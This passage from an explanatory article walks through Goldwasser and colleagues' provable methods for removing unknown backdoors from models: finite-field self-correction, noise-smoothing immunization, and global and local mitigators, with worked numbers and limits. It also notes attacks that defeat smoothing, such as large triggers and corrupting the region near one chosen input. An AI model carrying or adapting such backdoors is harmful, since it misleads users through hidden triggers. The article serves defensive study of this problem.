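3. Repeat 15 times with a new *r* each time, and take the most common result.

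For instance, let *h*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ modulo 101. There are 10,201 possible inputs, and the attacker has corrupted the model's output on 102 of them. One is (10, 20), where the correct answer is 29 but the model returns 0. If the user draws *r* = (50, 70), then *x* + *r* is (60, 90). The model returns 24 for (60, 90) and 96 for (50, 70). Subtracting gives 24 − 96 = −72, which is 29 modulo 101.

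*r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any input, so each has a 1% chance of being corrupted. One subtraction therefore goes wrong at most 2% of the time. The majority can be wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 results are wrong, which has a probability of at most about 1.5 in ten billion.

The user never finds out whether the attacker had corrupted *x*. Choosing the corrupted inputs cleverly doesn't help the attacker, because the user picks *r* after the model is finished. Each subtraction is right more than half the time as long as the model is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, and a test of clean accuracy would reveal a higher error rate.

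### Averaging over nearby inputs

Few real tasks are linear over a finite field. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence that also questions the model about other inputs, but only ones close to *x*. They call it evaluation-time immunization because it works while the model is in use. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

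*h̃*(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *t*),

where *t* is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. This closely resembles randomized smoothing, an existing defence against adversarial examples.

If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, then for any two inputs *x* and *y*

|*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2/σ) · ‖*x* − *y*‖,

where *e*√2 is about 3.84. With σ = 10, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most 0.38. This is true however maliciously the attacker built the model, because the noisy copies of the original input and those of the triggered one cover almost the same region.

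Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real differences between inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, the average error grows by at most 2*L*σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values.

The worst-case bounds can be discouraging. In the paper's example, *L* is *d* to the power −¾ and σ is the model's original error times *d* to the power ¼. With 10,000 input values and an original error of 0.05, the error could rise to 0.15. In return, triggers that move the input by about 0.03 or less would change the output by at most 0.25, but turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves the input by 1. However, Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which smoothing did little harm to several real networks, and users can measure the accuracy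 loss for their own model. The protection against small triggers doesn't depend on the assumptions about the task.

The number of noisy copies needed doesn't depend on the size of the input, but the paper's bound requires about 1,060 copies per input to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

Immunization fails against triggers that are large compared with σ, so an attacker who knows σ can use a bigger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues say an attacker could also modify their signature backdoor to keep working under the noise. The 2024 paper describes another attack on smoothing, which corrupts the model's answers on everything near one chosen input. Smoothing at that input then averages mostly wrong answers, while clean accuracy hardly changes because the corrupted region is small. The finite-field method avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs drawn from the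 whole range.

### What counts as removal

To apply that method more widely, Goldwasser and colleagues first define what it means to remove a backdoor they know nothing about. Many functions are accurate enough for a given task, and a backdoor, in their definition, is any malicious way of choosing among those functions. Removing it means replacing the attacker's choice with a harmless one.

The defender first settles on a canonical distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. A mitigator is a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples of the task. It is secure if, for every suspect whose error is at most ε₀, two things hold except with negligible probability:

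- The error of the result is at most ε₁.
- The result is distributed practically as if it came from the canonical distribution, whatever the suspect was.

The result can still be wrong on some inputs, as any model can, but the attacker has essentially no say in which.

In the strict sense of "practically", even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing the purified model from a canonical one. In a looser sense, which suits tasks with numerical answers, the purified model's answer to every input must be within a distance δ of the canonical answer.

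The user can check the suspect model's error on a modest number of clean examples, but usually has to assume that the true labels have a suitable structure. That assumption is about the task, which the attacker doesn't control. In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, by contrast, the attacker chose the functions and the trigger was random.

Removal also has to take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could just replace the suspect model. This rules out a guarantee for every task. If the true labels had no pattern, the suspect model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the correct label for *x*, and querying it would be no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples.

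### Rebuilding the whole model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results about two types of mitigator. A global mitigator returns a complete new model, and a local mitigator returns a clean answer to one input at a time.

Their global mitigator covers tasks with *n* inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

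½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority vote is ½-heavy. Decision trees of limited depth and functions of only a few inputs are also heavy, though τ shrinks as they get more complicated.

The mitigator first queries the suspect using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities that have large weights in a function. It then discards the suspect's weights and estimates new ones for these parities from clean labelled examples. If the suspect is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. In the majority example, the four real parities then have weights of at least 0.33 in the suspect, while all others have at most 0.17. The algorithm therefore produces the same list for every sufficiently accurate suspect, and the new model uses nothing else from the suspect.

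"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition. For yes-or-no answers, the suspect's error can be at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the majority vote. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 input variables, τ can be as low as 1/64, which allows about 1.7 errors per million examples. Confirming such a low rate would take almost 1.8 million test examples without a single error. The benefit is speed. For trees of depth log₂ *n*, the mitigator runs in time polynomial in *n*, and computer scientists conjecture that no algorithm can learn functions like these that fast from random examples alone.

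### One clean answer at a time

The local mitigators cover tasks where the input is a list of *n* real numbers, drawn uniformly from a convex region such as a ball, and the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The subtraction from the finite-field example doesn't work here, because real numbers don't wrap around. If *x* is near the edge of the region, *x* + *r* often falls outside it, where the suspect model's accuracy isn't guaranteed. Even when *x* + *r* stays inside the region, its distribution depends on *x*, which the attacker may have chosen.

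Goldwasser and colleagues instead use two points on a straight line through *x*. They pick the first at random from the region and draw the line from *x* through it to the region's edge. They then pick the second on that line, favouring distances far from *x* just enough that this point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. Picking it evenly along the line would put too many points near *x*. If *x* were the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half the points would land within half the radius of *x*, where only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume lies.

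Two points on a line are enough to work out the value at *x*. If they lie at distances *a* and *b* from *x*, the estimate is

[*a* · *f*(point at *b*) − *b* · *f*(point at *a*)] / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose the distances are 0.9 and 0.8 and the suspect returns 4.7 and 4.4. The estimate is (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.8 × 4.7)/0.1 = 2.0. If the suspect had returned 4.41 instead of 4.4, the estimate would be 2.09, so an error of 0.01 in the answer becomes an error of 0.09 in the estimate. Random points in many dimensions tend to be far from *x* and at similar distances from it, which magnifies errors even more. The mitigator discards the worst pairs, repeats the process and takes the median, because a minority of corrupted answers can't move the median far.

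This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on *n*. But to guarantee answers within δ, both the true labels and the suspect model's answers must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on at least 99% of inputs. When *n* is 100, that is 2,000 times more precise than the answers the user gets back. The proof uses 3,200 pairs of queries per answer to reduce the chance of failure to about one in 5,500, though fewer would probably be enough.

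### Averaging out the attacker's influence

With this basic method, the attacker can't push an answer outside the error band but can choose where in the band it falls. A modified version prevents any consistent push in one direction, provided that the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. The user compares the suspect model's answers with the true labels on some clean examples, estimates the systematic error and subtracts it. The resulting estimates are spread symmetrically around the correct answer, although some may still be far off.

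The user then has to average these estimates without letting the bad ones dominate, a problem known as robust mean estimation. The standard technique splits the estimates into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. But if a third of the estimates are corrupted, even batches of two contain a corrupted one 5 times out of 9, so most of the averages are corrupted too. Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the order, taking the median of each batch and then averaging the medians. A median stays reliable as long as most of its batch is uncorrupted, and because the estimates are symmetric, the average of the medians isn't biased.

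With the constants in the paper's proof, the bound on the chance of failure drops below 100% only with more than about 10¹⁷ labelled examples. The method may work with far fewer, but the proof doesn't show that.

A similar method handles polynomials of degree *d* by fitting a curve through *d* + 1 points on the line instead of two. Errors can grow by a factor of 4(80*nd*²)ᵈ, which is about four billion for a quadratic function of 100 inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a closely related goal. Their example forces a factor of only about *n* to the power *d*/4, or around 10 in this case, so a better method or proof might still give a much smaller factor than four billion.

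In the table, *s* is a number the user raises to make failure less likely.

| True labels close to | What the user gets | Clean labelled examples | Queries to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A τ-heavy function of ±1 inputs | A whole new model | Needed; more as τ shrinks | Polynomial in *n*, 1/τ and *s* |
| A linear function | One answer at a time | None | Proportional to *s* |
| A linear function with symmetric noise | One answer at a time, with no systematic bias | *s* per answer | 2*s* per answer |
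| A polynomial of degree *d* | One answer at a time | None | *s*(*d* + 1) per answer |

### What a user can do with this

The 2024 guarantees don't yet cover image or language models. Photographs aren't spread evenly over the space of possible pixel values, and nobody has shown that "contains a truck" is close to a low-degree polynomial of the pixels. Sentences are harder still, because there is no obvious way to add two of them or draw a straight line between them. An encoder outputs a representation rather than a label, so there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same kind of removal is possible for broader families of tasks that are common in real data, and whether a defender could do better by reading the model's weights, which none of their methods does.

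Because these methods don't need the weights, they would work equally well on an obfuscated model or one that the user can reach only through a company's server. But immunization and the local mitigators leave the suspect model unchanged. The user has to run the correction for every answer, which takes many queries, and anyone who calls the model directly is still exposed to the backdoor. Only the global mitigator produces a model that can replace the suspect.

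Fine-tuning and re-initialization also treat every model alike and don't require finding a trigger. They change the weights once, work on ordinary image and language models, and have removed many real backdoors. But there is no reason to expect them to remove the next one, because their success depends on where the attacker put the backdoor. The 2024 guarantees depend on the task instead, so reading the paper doesn't help an attacker.

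Distillation into a fresh network, as in MIMIC, is the practical method most similar to the global mitigator. MIMIC's student imitates the suspect model's outputs and can pick up the backdoor from them. The global mitigator uses the suspect model only to get a list that any accurate suspect model would have produced, and it learns everything else from clean data.
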